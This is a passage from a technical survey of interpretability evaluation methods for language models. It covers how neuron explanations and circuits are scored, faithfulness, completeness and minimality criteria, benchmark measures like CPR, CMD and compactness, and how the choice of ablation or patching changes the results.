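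Huang and colleagues explain how a wrong description can get a perfect score. Suppose a neuron responds only to "2000" and its description is "the years 2000 and 2001". The five top excerpts all contain "2000", so they fit the description. The mistake can be detected only if one of the five random excerpts contains "2001". If one excerpt in a thousand contains it, the chance of detection is 0.5%. Selection on noise probably adds to the problem, because a correlation based on ten excerpts is imprecise, and the best 0.6% of 300,000 such scores will include many that are high by chance. Among the 300 neurons, descriptions with higher scores were not more accurate (the correlation was −0.1), although all the scores lay in a narrow range.

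*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) examines the measures used to score explanations. Its introductory example is a neuron that is active on pets, tested on six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. *Recall* is the share of the active pictures that fit the explanation, *precision* is the share of the fitting pictures on which the neuron is active, and the Jaccard index combines the two.

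| Explanation | Recall | Precision | Jaccard index |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Checking whether a neuron's top-activating inputs fit an explanation measures recall. For a neuron that responds to pets, recall can't distinguish the explanation "pet" from the broader "animal", and precision alone can't distinguish it from the narrower "dog" or "cat".

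Oikarinen and colleagues turned this into two sanity checks. The *missing-labels test* takes the right explanation for a neuron and randomly removes half of the inputs that fit it, to imitate an explanation that is too narrow. The *extra-labels test* adds random inputs until twice as many fit, to imitate one that is too broad. A sound measure should give a lower score after either change. They required this for more than 90% of neurons, in tests on real vision and language models and on simulated neurons.

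Only five of 18 measures passed both tests: correlation, cosine similarity, the Jaccard index, the F1 score (another combination of precision and recall), and the area under the precision-recall curve. Recall never fell in the extra-labels test. When the inputs were a random sample, correlation fell for over 99% of real neurons in both tests. When half the inputs were those that activated the neuron most, as in the GPT-4 scoring, correlation fell for only 60% in the extra-labels test. Most failures involved rarely active neurons. For neurons active on more than a tenth of inputs, every measure except recall could detect the extra labels.

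The checks are deliberately easy, so a measure can pass them without being good. But a further test on neurons with known functions, such as the output neurons of a classifier, gave a similar result. On a scale where 1 means every correct explanation ranks above every incorrect one, correlation scored 0.88 with a random sample and 0.66 with the half-and-half sample.

Researchers have a practical reason to favour the most active inputs. If a neuron responds to one input in 10,000, a random sample of 1,000 will probably contain none that activate it. Survey statisticians handle rare groups by oversampling them and then giving each member less weight, so that the group counts in proportion to its size. Researchers can do the same with inputs by sampling from every level of activation and weighting each level by how often it occurs. They can also do it with neurons. In a layer of 1,000, they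 can measure the top ten and a random 50 of the rest, and count each of the 50 about twenty times.

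## Testing a selected set by keeping it or removing it

Ablating the complement tests whether a selected set is enough, and ablating the set itself tests whether the model needs it.

### The faithfulness score

Either experiment yields a logit difference, which is hard to interpret without two others: the full model's, and that of a model with every component ablated. The *faithfulness score* combines the three:

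$$f(C)=\frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $m(C)$ is the logit difference with only the set $C$ intact, $m(M)$ is the full model's, and $m(\varnothing)$ is the fully ablated model's. Suppose the full model has a logit difference of 3, the fully ablated model −1, the selected set alone 2 and the complement alone 0. Then

$$f(\text{set})=\frac{2-(-1)}{3-(-1)}=0.75\qquad f(\text{complement})=\frac{0-(-1)}{3-(-1)}=0.25$$

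Some researchers call the complement's score *completeness*. Confusingly, a low score is good, because a complement that can still do the task must contain something the set lacks.

The two scores add up to 1 in this example, as they always do when the effects of components are additive, but they may not in a real model. If the set and its complement each contain a working copy of the same mechanism, both score 1. If the task needs parts from both, both can score 0. Readers therefore can't infer one score from the other when a paper reports only one.

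With ablation by patching, a score of 0 means that the model prefers the second input's answer, because a model with every component ablated behaves as it does on that input. In the example, the model is undecided at a score of 0.25. If the second input swaps the two names and the model is just as confident about it, the baseline is −3 and the model is undecided at a score of 0.5.

### Completeness and minimality

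Wang and colleagues used a simpler measure, the gap between the logit differences of the full model, $F(M)$, and the circuit, $F(C)$. Their circuit for the Mary-and-John task has 26 attention heads. With all other heads set to their average values, the gap was 0.46 out of 3.56, so the circuit kept 87% of the model's performance. They didn't ablate the MLP blocks in this test, so the result shows that the other heads are largely dispensable but doesn't show that the 26 heads could do the task by themselves.

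A smaller circuit did even better on this measure. It left out both the heads that lower the correct name's logit and the backup heads that take over when the main heads are ablated. Its gap was 0.1, probably because the two omissions roughly cancel.

Wang and colleagues therefore added a stricter criterion, which they also call *completeness*. For every subset $K$ of the circuit, removing $K$ from the circuit and removing it from the full model should leave the two with similar performance. The gap between them should be small for every $K$:

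$$\big|F(C\setminus K)-F(M\setminus K)\big|$$

Suppose a model contains two copies of a mechanism. The logit difference is 3 with either copy alone and −1 with neither. A researcher who finds only the first copy has a circuit with a perfect faithfulness score. But if $K$ is that whole copy, removing $K$ from both the circuit and the model drops the circuit to −1 and leaves the model at 3. This gap of 4 shows that the circuit is missing the second copy.

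A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, so Wang and colleagues tried only some of them. Random subsets and whole groups of heads with the same function gave small gaps for the full circuit but large ones for the smaller circuit. They then searched for the worst subset by adding one head at a time, and found gaps of up to 3.09 even for the full circuit. That is 87% of the model's logit difference, so the circuit fails the strict form of the criterion. Most of the subsets this search found mixed heads from several groups, and it is unclear what they have in common.

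*Minimality* is the requirement that a circuit contain nothing superfluous. For each component $v$, there should be some set $K$ whose prior removal makes $v$ matter:

$$\big|F(C\setminus(K\cup\{v\}))-F(C\setminus K)\big|$$

The prior removal is necessary because of redundancy. If a circuit contains both copies of the mechanism, removing part of one copy changes nothing while the other remains. All 26 heads passed, with effects of at least 1% of the original logit difference. The test is lenient because researchers may pick a different $K$ for each head, and a head passes if it matters in just one situation, even a contrived one.

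### Statistical tests of published circuits

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned such criteria into statistical tests. They defined a circuit as a set of *edges*, the connections through which one component's output reaches a later component. Ablating an edge changes the input of only one later component.

Three of their tests are strict:

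- *Equivalence*: the circuit outperforms the full model on about half of all inputs (they allowed 40% to 60%).
- *Independence*: once one has removed the circuit, the remaining model's score on an input is statistically unrelated to the full model's score.
- *Minimality*: removing any edge of the circuit changes the score more than removing most edges of a randomly added path, which presumably does nothing useful.

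They applied these to six circuits. Two came from programs compiled into the weights of a transformer, so the correct circuit was known in advance. Researchers had found the other four in trained models. The Mary-and-John and greater-than circuits are in GPT-2 small, and the induction and docstring circuits are in much smaller transformers. The induction circuit continues a sequence that occurred earlier in the text, and the docstring circuit predicts variable names in code documentation.

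| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both compiled programs | pass | pass | pass |
| Induction | fail | pass | pass |
| Docstring | fail | fail | pass |
| Mary-and-John | fail | fail | fail |
| Greater-than | fail | fail | fail |

The failures on equivalence are weaker evidence against the circuits than they seem, because the test counts only whether the circuit or the model does better on each input, not by how much. A circuit that always falls short of the model by 0.01 fails, while one that is wrong by 2 in a random direction passes. Passing the equivalence or independence test is also weak evidence, since it means only that the test detected no significant deviation, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often their tests miss one.

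The minimality failures mean that one can delete about 20% of the edges in the Mary-and-John circuit, and about half of those in the greater-than circuit, with little loss of faithfulness. This is compatible with the pass that Wang and colleagues reported, because they could disable other heads before testing each one, whereas Shi and colleagues removed single edges from an otherwise intact circuit. A redundant edge therefore counts as unnecessary in Shi and colleagues' test.

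Their two more lenient tests compare a circuit with 100 random ones. A circuit passes the first if it is more faithful than at least 96 of them, and the second if removing it does more damage than removing at least 96 of them. The Mary-and-John and greater-than circuits passed the first test against random circuits with 90% of the model's edges, and the other two passed against random circuits with 30%. All four passed the second test when compared with equally many random edges from outside the circuit. When the random edges could come from anywhere in the model, the docstring circuit failed.

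When Shi and colleagues ablated by patching, removing the Mary-and-John or greater-than circuit did more damage than removing the entire model. This did not happen when they ablated with zeros. They conclude that the damage from removing a circuit is not enough to judge it by.

### Matched random controls and held-out data

A large ablation effect still needs a comparison, because ablating many components of any kind may disrupt a model. The random circuits of Shi and colleagues have the same number of edges as the circuit under test, but may differ from it in every other way. A *matched random control* has the same size, component types and layers as the selected set, and gets the same intervention. For a set of neurons, researchers can build one by drawing a random unselected neuron from the same layer for each selected neuron, then repeat the whole draw many times. For zero ablation, the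 control should also match the size of the activations, because zeroing a neuron that was already near zero has little effect.

If the controls are not matched to the selected set by layer, the comparison may partly measure the effect of depth, as with the regulatory heads in Geneformer. Using more controls also makes a chance win less likely. A set that is no better than random will beat all its controls a quarter of the time if there are three, and one time in a hundred if there are 99.

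Even a well-matched control doesn't correct for testing a set on the examples used to select it. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark with public training, validation and test data and a secret final test set. The Mary-and-John sentences in the secret set use names and objects that don't appear in the public data. The secret set for multiple-choice questions about colours has only 50 questions, so small differences between methods on it are mostly noise.

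Changing only the names in the same sentence patterns is still an easy test. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) tested circuits on other variants of the Mary-and-John task, using attribution patching to select 5% of the edges in GPT-2. The circuit found on ordinary two-person sentences had a faithfulness of 0.07 on such sentences, −0.41 on a variant with filler and −0.62 on one with three people. But this circuit was hardly faithful even on ordinary sentences, and the circuit found on the filler variant scored higher on them, at 0.33, so fitting one variant too closely doesn't fully explain the drop.

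### Curves over the size of the set

The choice of 5% is arbitrary, and a method that looks poor at 5% may look good at 10%. Since a ranking provides a selected set of every size, one can plot the faithfulness score against the share $k$ of the model that one keeps. Mueller and colleagues measure it at ten sizes (0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 50% and 100%) and summarise the curve by two areas:

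$$\mathrm{CPR}=\int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk\qquad\qquad \mathrm{CMD}=\int_0^1\big|1-f(C_k)\big|\,dk$$

CPR, the *integrated circuit performance ratio*, is the average faithfulness score over all sizes, and higher is better. CMD, the *integrated circuit-model distance*, is the average distance of that score from 1, and 0 is best. Mueller and colleagues propose both because researchers had used "faithfulness" for two goals: finding the components that help with a task, and finding all the components that affect it.

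The six-neuron layer A from the first section shows the difference. Its neurons contribute +3.0, +1.0, +0.5, +0.4, −0.3 and −0.6, for a total of 4.0. One can rank them by signed or by absolute effect, and here the areas use every size from none to six:

| Order | Faithfulness with 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 neurons | CPR | CMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed: n1, n2, n3, n4, n5, n6 | 0.75, 1.00, 1.13, 1.23, 1.15, 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.21 |
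| Absolute: n1, n2, n6, n3, n4, n5 | 0.75, 1.00, 0.85, 0.98, 1.08, 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.17 |

Each order is correct by its own standard and scores better on one measure. The signed order gets the higher CPR because it adds the components with negative effects, n5 and n6, last, which raises the middle of the curve above 1. CMD counts that rise as an error, so it penalises a method for correctly identifying the components with negative effects and ranking them last.

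The absolute order doesn't reliably have the lowest CMD either. The order n1, n2, n5, n3, n6, n4 has a slightly lower CMD, 0.16, although it puts n5, the weakest neuron, third. CMD is low when the running total stays close to the model's total, which can happen by chance when neurons that raise the total alternate with neurons that lower it.

Arora, Acharya and colleagues, who developed Matryoshka attribution, raise two objections to CPR. First, the logit difference has no upper limit, so very high scores at some sizes can hide failures at others. Second, the area is computed on a linear scale in $k$, so large sets dominate it even though the ten sizes are closely spaced at the small end.

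The second problem can be quantified, because the benchmark approximates the area by joining neighbouring points with straight lines, which gives each measurement a fixed weight. The measurement at 50% has a weight of 0.40. The four at 1% or below have a combined weight of only 0.014, although those are the sizes at which a person could hope to study the components. The last measurement, with the whole model intact, has a weight of 0.25 and a score of 1 for every ranking. A random order therefore gets a CPR of about 0.25 even if its sets fail at every size up to half the model. Its CMD is then about 0.75, and the random rankings in the benchmark scored between 0.68 and 0.75.

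The first problem can make a bad ranking score higher than a perfect one. Suppose a method scores 0 at every size up to 20%, overshoots to 2 at 50%, and necessarily scores 1 at 100%. Its CPR is 2 × 0.40 + 0.25 = 1.05, while a ranking that reproduced the model exactly at every size would get 1.00.

### Compactness

Arora, Acharya and colleagues propose *compactness* as a remedy for both problems. For each size, they compute the share $a(k)$ of inputs on which the selected set, with the complement patched, still prefers the right answer to the second input's answer. They then average this share over a logarithmic scale:

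$$\text{Compactness}=\frac{1}{\log k_n-\log k_1}\sum_{i}\big(\log k_{i+1}-\log k_i\big)\,\frac{a(k_i)+a(k_{i+1})}{2}$$

The share can't exceed 1, so success at one size can make up for at most one equal failure at another. On the logarithmic scale, going from 0.1% to 1% of the model counts as much as going from 10% to 100%. With the benchmark's sizes, sets between 0.1% and 1% account for a third of compactness but less than a hundredth of CPR. A random order that succeeds only with the whole model intact has a compactness of about 0.05.

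However, compactness does not measure the margin by which the right answer wins. In the example at the start of this section, a set with a faithfulness score of 0.26 gives the right answer only a small margin, yet counts as much as a set with a score of 1. Compactness also misses a component that contributes a good deal without changing which answer wins. It is therefore a better test of whether a small set can get the answer right than of whether the set works like the model.

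### How the methods compare

The benchmark covers four models of up to 8 billion parameters and four tasks: Mary-and-John, arithmetic with numbers of up to two digits, the colour questions, and school science questions. In Mueller and colleagues' 2025 results, integrated gradients applied to edges did best on average, with a CMD between 0.00 and 0.22, far below the scores of the random rankings. Scores for whole heads and MLP blocks were much worse, largely because keeping a head counts as keeping all its outgoing edges, so such circuits can't be as small.

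Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, report on a competition that used the same benchmark. Three teams entered eight methods for finding circuits. The most successful on CPR, a hybrid ensemble, averaged the scores from three versions of attribution patching and a learned mask. Another team resampled the training data to find edges whose scores kept changing sign, and discarded them. A third scored whole paths from input to output. Results for the Mary-and-John task in two models show how uneven the progress was:

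| Method | CPR, GPT-2 small | CPR, Qwen2.5 0.5B | CMD, GPT-2 small | CMD, Qwen2.5 0.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 1.20 | 0.26 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.85 | 1.63 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Patching each edge | 2.30 | 1.21 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| Path scoring | 2.24 | 0.35 | 0.02 | 0.57 |
| Hybrid ensemble | 2.43 | 1.88 | 0.03 | 0.02 |

Path scoring is among the best methods in GPT-2 small but among the worst in Qwen. Patching each edge separately, the usual reference for faster methods, also does badly on CMD in Qwen. Mueller and colleagues suggest that it was too slow to run on enough examples, and that the effects of removing edges one at a time may not predict the effect of removing many together.

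Most of the GPT-2 figures can't come from a single ranking. Because CMD averages the absolute distance from 1, it can never be smaller than the distance between CPR and 1. A curve with a CPR of 2.30 must have a CMD of at least 1.30, but the table lists 0.02. The two columns must therefore come from different selected sets, presumably with edges sorted by signed score for CPR and by absolute score for CMD. This weakens the objection that CMD penalizes methods for finding opponents, but it also means that a method can lead on both measures without producing a single ranking that scores well on both.

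In September 2026, Matryoshka attribution led the benchmark's public leaderboard with an average CPR of 5.6 on the secret test set, against 1.95 for the runner-up. The gap is too large to be noise, but 5.6 is a strange score for faithfulness, because it means that the selected edges favour the right answer, on average, over five times as strongly as the full model does, measured from the ablated baseline. The method has become very good at leaving out edges that work against the right answer.

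Arora, Acharya and colleagues trained it to do this, since their objective was to maximise the logit difference. For whole heads and MLP blocks, they also tried a loss based on KL divergence, which rewards matching probabilities instead of making the right answer as dominant as possible. With this loss, the average CPR fell from 1.67 to 0.98, while compactness stayed at 0.52. So the higher CPR did not mean that a smaller set could get the answer right.

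For edges, which method is better depends on the measure. On the validation data, Matryoshka attribution had an average CPR of 6.59, compared with 1.56 for integrated gradients, but integrated gradients had a compactness of 0.93, compared with 0.83 for Matryoshka. Drawing small budgets more often during training raised Matryoshka's compactness to 0.92 and lowered its CPR only slightly. Anyone who wants a short list of edges to study therefore has no reason to prefer the standard form of Matryoshka, even though Matryoshka won the leaderboard.

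A ranking also can't do equally well on both tests. Matryoshka attribution normally learns which components to keep. Arora, Acharya and colleagues trained another version to find the components whose patching switches the model to the second input's answer. That version did better than the normal one when they removed the top components, and worse when they kept them.

### Checks against known answers

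All these measures score a ranking by the model's behaviour under ablation. Researchers can check a ranking directly if they know which components perform the task. Mueller and colleagues trained a network to perform the Mary-and-John task with a circuit they had specified in advance, then used AUROC to measure how well each method's scores separate the circuit's edges from all the others.

| Method | AUROC on the known circuit |
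|---|---|
| Integrated gradients, path through the activations | 0.81 |
| Attribution patching | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients, path through the inputs | 0.71 |
| Information flow routes | 0.71 |
| Random | 0.44 |
| Patching each edge | 0.28 |

The version of integrated gradients with the best average on the benchmark is only in the middle here. It ties with information flow routes, which makes no interventions and only checks how similar a component's output is to a later component's input. On CMD, information flow routes did no better than random for the same task in Gemma and Llama. Patching each edge was among the best methods in GPT-2 small but did worse than random on the known circuit. These disagreements are much larger than a few hundredths, a gap that would not be meaningful because random rankings should average 0.5 and three of them gave 0.44. However, the test covers only one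 network with one planted circuit, and a network trained to contain a tidy circuit may be easier or harder to analyse than an ordinary one.

A less artificial check uses components that other researchers have already identified in an ordinary model. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) studied how Llama 3.1 8B answers questions such as which month comes six months after August. The researchers found that the model first adds 6 and 8 to get 14, and later converts 14 into February. The addition happens largely in the MLP block of layer 18, where they identified 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the block, that help add plain numbers, months, weekdays and hours. The neurons form groups, one for each of several repeating signals like those in GPT-J.

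Arora, Acharya and colleagues measured *recall*, the share of these 28 neurons that a method puts in its top $k$. By chance, the top 1% of Llama's MLP neurons would contain 0.28 of the 28 on average, so even a few hits near the top are informative. Matryoshka attribution ranked the known neurons very high, at least as high as integrated gradients did. Two older mask methods found them no more often than chance. The averages over the same four tasks show which of the two measures would have revealed this:

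| Ranking of MLP neurons | CPR | Compactness |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.25 | 0.02 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.13 | 0.52 |
| Node pruning (older mask method) | 2.80 | 0.17 |
| Differentiable binary masking (older mask method) | 3.48 | 0.23 |
| Matryoshka attribution | 5.94 | 0.49 |

Both older mask methods score far better than integrated gradients on CPR but far worse on compactness, and recall of the known neurons agrees with the compactness ranking. Matryoshka attribution's recall depends on a small constant in the training algorithm. With the default value, its recall was also at chance, even though its CPR was still well above that of integrated gradients.

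Recall also has limitations. The 28 neurons are all in one layer, so a method gets no credit for finding important neurons in other layers and no penalty for ranking useless ones just as high. The list may also be incomplete, since it is a research finding rather than a specification.

Published circuits can be hard to use as a reference for the same reason. Wang and colleagues identified three heads in GPT-2 small as copying the right name to the output, including head 9.6 (layer 9, head 6). Matryoshka attribution and the older mask methods rank this head high, but integrated gradients and single-component patching rank it among the lowest. Wang and colleagues also listed head 11.2 as a backup for such heads, but all the methods that Arora, Acharya and colleagues compared rank it very low. Either all the methods or the published circuit must be wrong about head 11.2, and we can't tell which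 from recall alone.

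## How the choice of intervention and measure changes the result

Wang and colleagues reported that their circuit for the Mary-and-John task kept 87% of GPT-2 small's logit difference. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) tested the same circuit in other reasonable ways and got results from below 0% to well above 100%. Their measure was the circuit's logit difference as a percentage of the full model's. Unlike the faithfulness score, it does not subtract the fully ablated baseline. A result above 100% means the circuit's logit difference favors the right name by more than the full model's does, and a result below 0% means it favors the wrong name.

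| Change to the test | Effect on the circuit's score |
|---|---|
| Ablate connections (edges) instead of whole heads | much higher |
| Patch in values from another sentence instead of the mean | lower, though not significantly so for connections |
| Ablate at every token position, not only those the circuit specifies | lower |
| Compute the mean over more sentences | higher |
| Use "John and Mary … John" instead of "Mary and John … John" | higher |
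| Compute a percentage for each sentence, then average | much higher |

Wang and colleagues defined their circuit as a set of connections at particular token positions. The test that best fits this definition gave a median well over 100%.

The difference in the last row of the table comes from arithmetic alone. Suppose the model's logit difference is 4.0 on one sentence and 0.5 on another, and the circuit's is 3.0 and 1.0. The ratio of the averages is 89%, but the percentages for the individual sentences are 75% and 200%, which average 138%. Sentences on which the model has almost no preference can produce very large percentages, and Miller and colleagues found a few in the tens of thousands. Even without these outliers, the scores varied widely between sentences, so a circuit can match the model well on average but poorly on many individual sentences.

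Some of these choices have a right answer. If a circuit is specified as a set of connections, Miller and colleagues recommend testing it by ablating connections. Keeping whole components is too lenient, because it also keeps connections that the search rejected. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) measured the effect in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, using 75 circuits for copying a repeated sequence in Pythia models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. When they kept every outgoing connection of any component with at least one selected connection, accuracy was up to 85 percentage points higher than when they kept only the selected connections.

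### Corrupting the input

Patching needs a second input, and researchers have to decide how to make it. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared two ways of corrupting a prompt. One adds random noise to the vectors of the key tokens, and the other replaces those tokens with similar ones, for example changing "The Eiffel Tower" to "The Colosseum". They ran the model on the corrupted prompt, restored activations from the original prompt, and measured how far this moved the output back toward the correct answer.

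In GPT-2 XL, restoring MLP outputs after adding noise gave a clear peak around layer 16 for factual questions. The peak was two to five times as high as with token replacement, where it hardly stood out. On some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J, however, token replacement gave the sharper result.

Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise disrupts the model's normal mechanism as well as removing information. On unaltered Mary-and-John sentences, the heads that copy the right name give it 0.58 of their attention on average. When noise corrupted the second "John", they split their attention between the two names, at 0.26 and 0.21. Restoring the earlier heads that direct their attention recovered 49% of the logit difference, compared with 104% after token replacement. This is decent evidence against using noise, but it comes from a single task in a small model.

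The choice of corrupted token also affects which heads are found. Zhang and Nanda found at most one of the three name-copying heads when they corrupted the second "John", but almost every technique found all three when they corrupted the first "John" and "Mary" instead. Changing the second "John" alters the information about which name is repeated, whereas changing the other two alters the names themselves. A head can matter for one kind of information and not the other, so one corruption can miss heads that another finds.

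### What a replacement value removes

Miller and colleagues show by example that the correct circuit can depend on the ablation method. They used a small transformer compiled from a program that outputs, at each position, the proportion of earlier characters that are "x". One connection carries only the positions of the characters, which are the same for every input. Patching in values from another input therefore changes nothing, so the connection isn't part of the correct circuit under patching. It is part of the circuit under zero ablation, which destroys the position information. Three search methods based on patching scored perfectly against the patching circuit but imperfectly against the zero-ablation circuit.

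*Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, splits a component's activation into its average over some set of texts and its deviation from that average on the current input:

$$a_c(x)=\mu_c+\delta_c(x)$$

Zero ablation removes both a component's average output and its deviation from that average, $\delta_c(x)$. Mean ablation removes only $\delta_c(x)$, and patching replaces it with $\delta_c(x')$. A component with a large average and almost no deviation will therefore look important under zero ablation and unimportant under the other two.

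The constant part depends on the texts. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes a programming task in which the two prompts of a pair always used the same variable name, so patching between them could not reveal the part of the circuit that copies the name. In early experiments, patching made it easier to get good scores but produced unsatisfying circuits, and the study used mean ablation instead.

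### Twelve neurons with a nearly constant signal

In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz gave Qwen3-0.6B ten questions about capitals, each with two options such as "A. Paris" and "B. Stockholm". Yavuz measured the margin, which is the logit difference between the right and wrong letters. Yavuz selected twelve MLP neurons from two layers for their effect under zero ablation and then tried other interventions on them, always at the last token of the prompt.

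| Intervention | Fall in the margin |
|---|---|
| Zero the 12 selected neurons | 27% |
| Zero the same 12 on ten new questions | 24% |
| Zero 12 random neurons from the same layers | 0% |
| Give the 12 their average over other capital questions | 0% |
| Give the 12 their values from a question with the same right letter | 0% |
| Give the 12 their values from a question with the other right letter | −1% |

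The group of twelve neurons passes the usual checks. It outperforms random neurons, it works on new questions, and the effects of its members add up almost exactly. The same neuron is the strongest on all ten questions. But the model answers just as well when the twelve neurons are set to the values they took on a question about a different country.

This happens because the neurons' activations hardly change between questions. The median activation is 2.53 in size, while the median deviation from a neuron's average on the other questions is 0.12. Zeroing a typical neuron therefore changes its activation about twenty times as much as swapping in a value from another question. If the effect is proportional to the change, swapping should move the margin by only about 1%, which fits the results. Zeroing removes a signal that the model needs for all these questions, and there is no evidence that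 this signal contains anything about Paris.

A random control can't detect this because it uses different neurons but the same intervention. It correctly shows that zeroing these twelve neurons does more damage than zeroing twelve others. But zeroing removes both a constant signal and information about the question, so the control can't show which loss caused the damage. Matching the random neurons for activation size wouldn't help. The right control intervenes on the same twelve neurons but changes the replacement values.

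The neurons may still matter a good deal. A constant addition to the residual stream can't by itself favour A on some questions and B on others, so the neurons probably act through later components, perhaps by helping the model treat the prompt as a multiple-choice question. Whether they belong to the circuit then depends on whether handling the format is part of the task. The experiment is also small, with one random group per question and no interventions before the last token. In Yavuz's second experiment, on questions that combine two facts, substituting values from other questions did substantial damage, so the effect of this control isn't always zero.

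### Damage from the replacement itself

Values from other inputs can also do far more damage than zeros. Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024), in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, replaced a random half of the attention neurons (the individual numbers in the heads' outputs) in Mistral 7B. The model's next-token accuracy fell from 60% to 50% with average values, to 48% with zeros, and to between 18% and 27% with values from random characters, random tokens or unrelated generated text. Yavuz's replacement values were probably harmless because they came from almost identical prompts.

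*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) distinguishes two ways that replacing a component's output can hurt the model's performance. *Deletion* removes information that the model needed, and *spoofing* inserts misleading information. Only the harm from deletion measures what the component contributed. With spoofing, a head that normally passes on "Mary" might instead pass on "Alice", or later components might receive a combination of signals that never occurred in training.

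Spoofing can be large in recent models too. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) compared patching, mean ablation and zero ablation on the top 0.1% of neurons in Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. Patching lowered accuracy the most, as expected if the second input steers the model towards a wrong answer.

To keep spoofing to a minimum, Li and Janson replace the component's output with whichever constant does the least damage on average:

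$$a^*=\arg\min_a\;\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\mathcal{L}\big(M(x;\,a_c\leftarrow a),\,M(x)\big)\Big]$$

$\mathcal{L}$ measures how far the ablated model's predictions are from the full model's. The replacement value starts at the component's mean, and gradient descent adjusts it to minimize $\mathcal{L}$. In theory, no replacement chosen independently of the input can do less damage than the best constant, because drawing values at random averages the damage of many constants, and that average can't be lower than the damage of the best one.

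They compared the methods on the attention heads and MLP blocks of GPT-2 small, using the Mary-and-John task. They also patched in values from the same sentence with different names, which preserves most of the context and should cause relatively little spoofing.

| Replacement | Optimal ablation's damage as a share of this method's (median component) | Rank correlation with patching |
|---|---|---|
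| Zero | 11% | 0.59 |
| Value from a random sentence | 18% | 0.83 |
| Mean | 33% | 0.83 |
| Optimal constant | 100% | 0.91 |

For the median component, about 89% of the damage from zeroing came from the choice of zero, since another constant would have removed just as much information about the sentence. The order of the components also changes with the intervention, and the zero-ablation ranking agrees least with the patching ranking.

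The choice of ablation also affects how good a published circuit looks. When Li and Janson ablated with the mean or with values from other sentences, their search found circuits with fewer connections than the one by Wang and colleagues and 84% to 85% less error. With optimal constants, the best circuit of the same size had only 29% less error. They take this as a sign that the published circuit contains most of the important parts and that other ablations had made it look worse than it is. But optimal constants may make a circuit look better than it is. Although they carry no information about the particular sentence, they are fitted to the task, so they can supply anything that all its sentences share, such as the fact that a name comes next.

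The choice of replacement values seems to matter more when more of the network is replaced. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) removed the five heads of Llama-3.1-8B that mattered most for grade-school mathematics. Performance on those problems fell by 40.6% when the heads' outputs were replaced with zeros and by 36.3% when they were replaced with means, a difference within the noise. Testing whether a small circuit is sufficient means replacing nearly everything else, and the result can then depend heavily on the replacement values. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) found circuits for predicting variable names in code documentation by patching everything outside the circuit, then tested them with mean ablation. The circuits in Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.2-3B scored 0.00, while the one in Llama-3.2-1B still scored 0.92.

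The accuracy that counts as complete failure also depends on the replacement value. Miller and colleagues tested Pythia-2.8B on a task where it had to name an athlete's sport, out of three. When they replaced everything with means, accuracy was about 33%, which is chance. When they patched everything with activations from a second prompt, which always concerned an athlete in a different sport, accuracy was 0% because the model named that athlete's sport. An accuracy of 30% is therefore a complete failure with mean replacement but a partial success with patching.

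The choice of intervention can also change how scoring methods compare. In their Matryoshka attribution work, Arora and colleagues repeated their benchmark using zeros in place of values from the second input. Gradient methods that had done well with patching did much worse. Matryoshka attribution did well in both settings, but it had an advantage because it was trained with the same kind of ablation used in the test.

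### Ablating the wrong numbers

An ablation can also fail to remove the component at all. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found such an error while checking existing code for zeroing attention heads. Each of the 12 heads in a layer of GPT-2 small produces 64 numbers. The attention block joins these into a list of 768 and multiplies it by a matrix, the *output projection*, before adding the result to the residual stream:

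$$\text{output}=W_O\,[z_1;z_2;\dots;z_{12}]=\sum_{h=1}^{12}W_O^{(h)}z_h$$

Removing head 3 requires zeroing $z_3$ before this multiplication. The faulty code zeroed the third group of 64 numbers afterwards, when each number already contained contributions from all 12 heads.

For example, suppose a block has two heads that produce 1 and 2, and the projection outputs their sum and the second minus the first, which gives (3, 1). Removing the first head should give (2, 2). Zeroing the first number after the projection instead gives (0, 1), which removes part of both heads' contributions and keeps part of the first head's.

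Huang tested both versions on a copying task, in which the model sees four words, then the first three again, and has to supply the fourth. Across all 144 heads, the correlation between the two sets of effects was 0.057, and the two top-five lists shared no heads. Two random lists of five would usually share none either, so the faulty ranking contained almost no information about the correct one. In DistilGPT2, a smaller model, the correlation was 0.001 and the top-five lists again shared no heads.

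The error is easy to miss because the faulty code still changes the model's output and produces a ranking. Huang's remedy is to test the intervention itself, checking that the ablation zeroes the chosen head's activations before the projection, leaves the other heads' activations unchanged, and has no effect once it is switched off.

### Measures with no room to move

Some measures can't show an effect even when the intervention is correct. Probability, for example, can't fall below zero. When Zhang and Nanda replaced the second "John", the model gave the original correct name a probability of only 0.03 on average, so restoring a head that opposes this name could lower that probability by at most 0.03. They counted a head as detected if its effect was more than two standard deviations from the mean, which here required a fall of more than 0.027. Head 11.10 strongly opposes the correct name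 but scored only −0.022, so they missed it. They did detect it using logit difference, which has no such floor.

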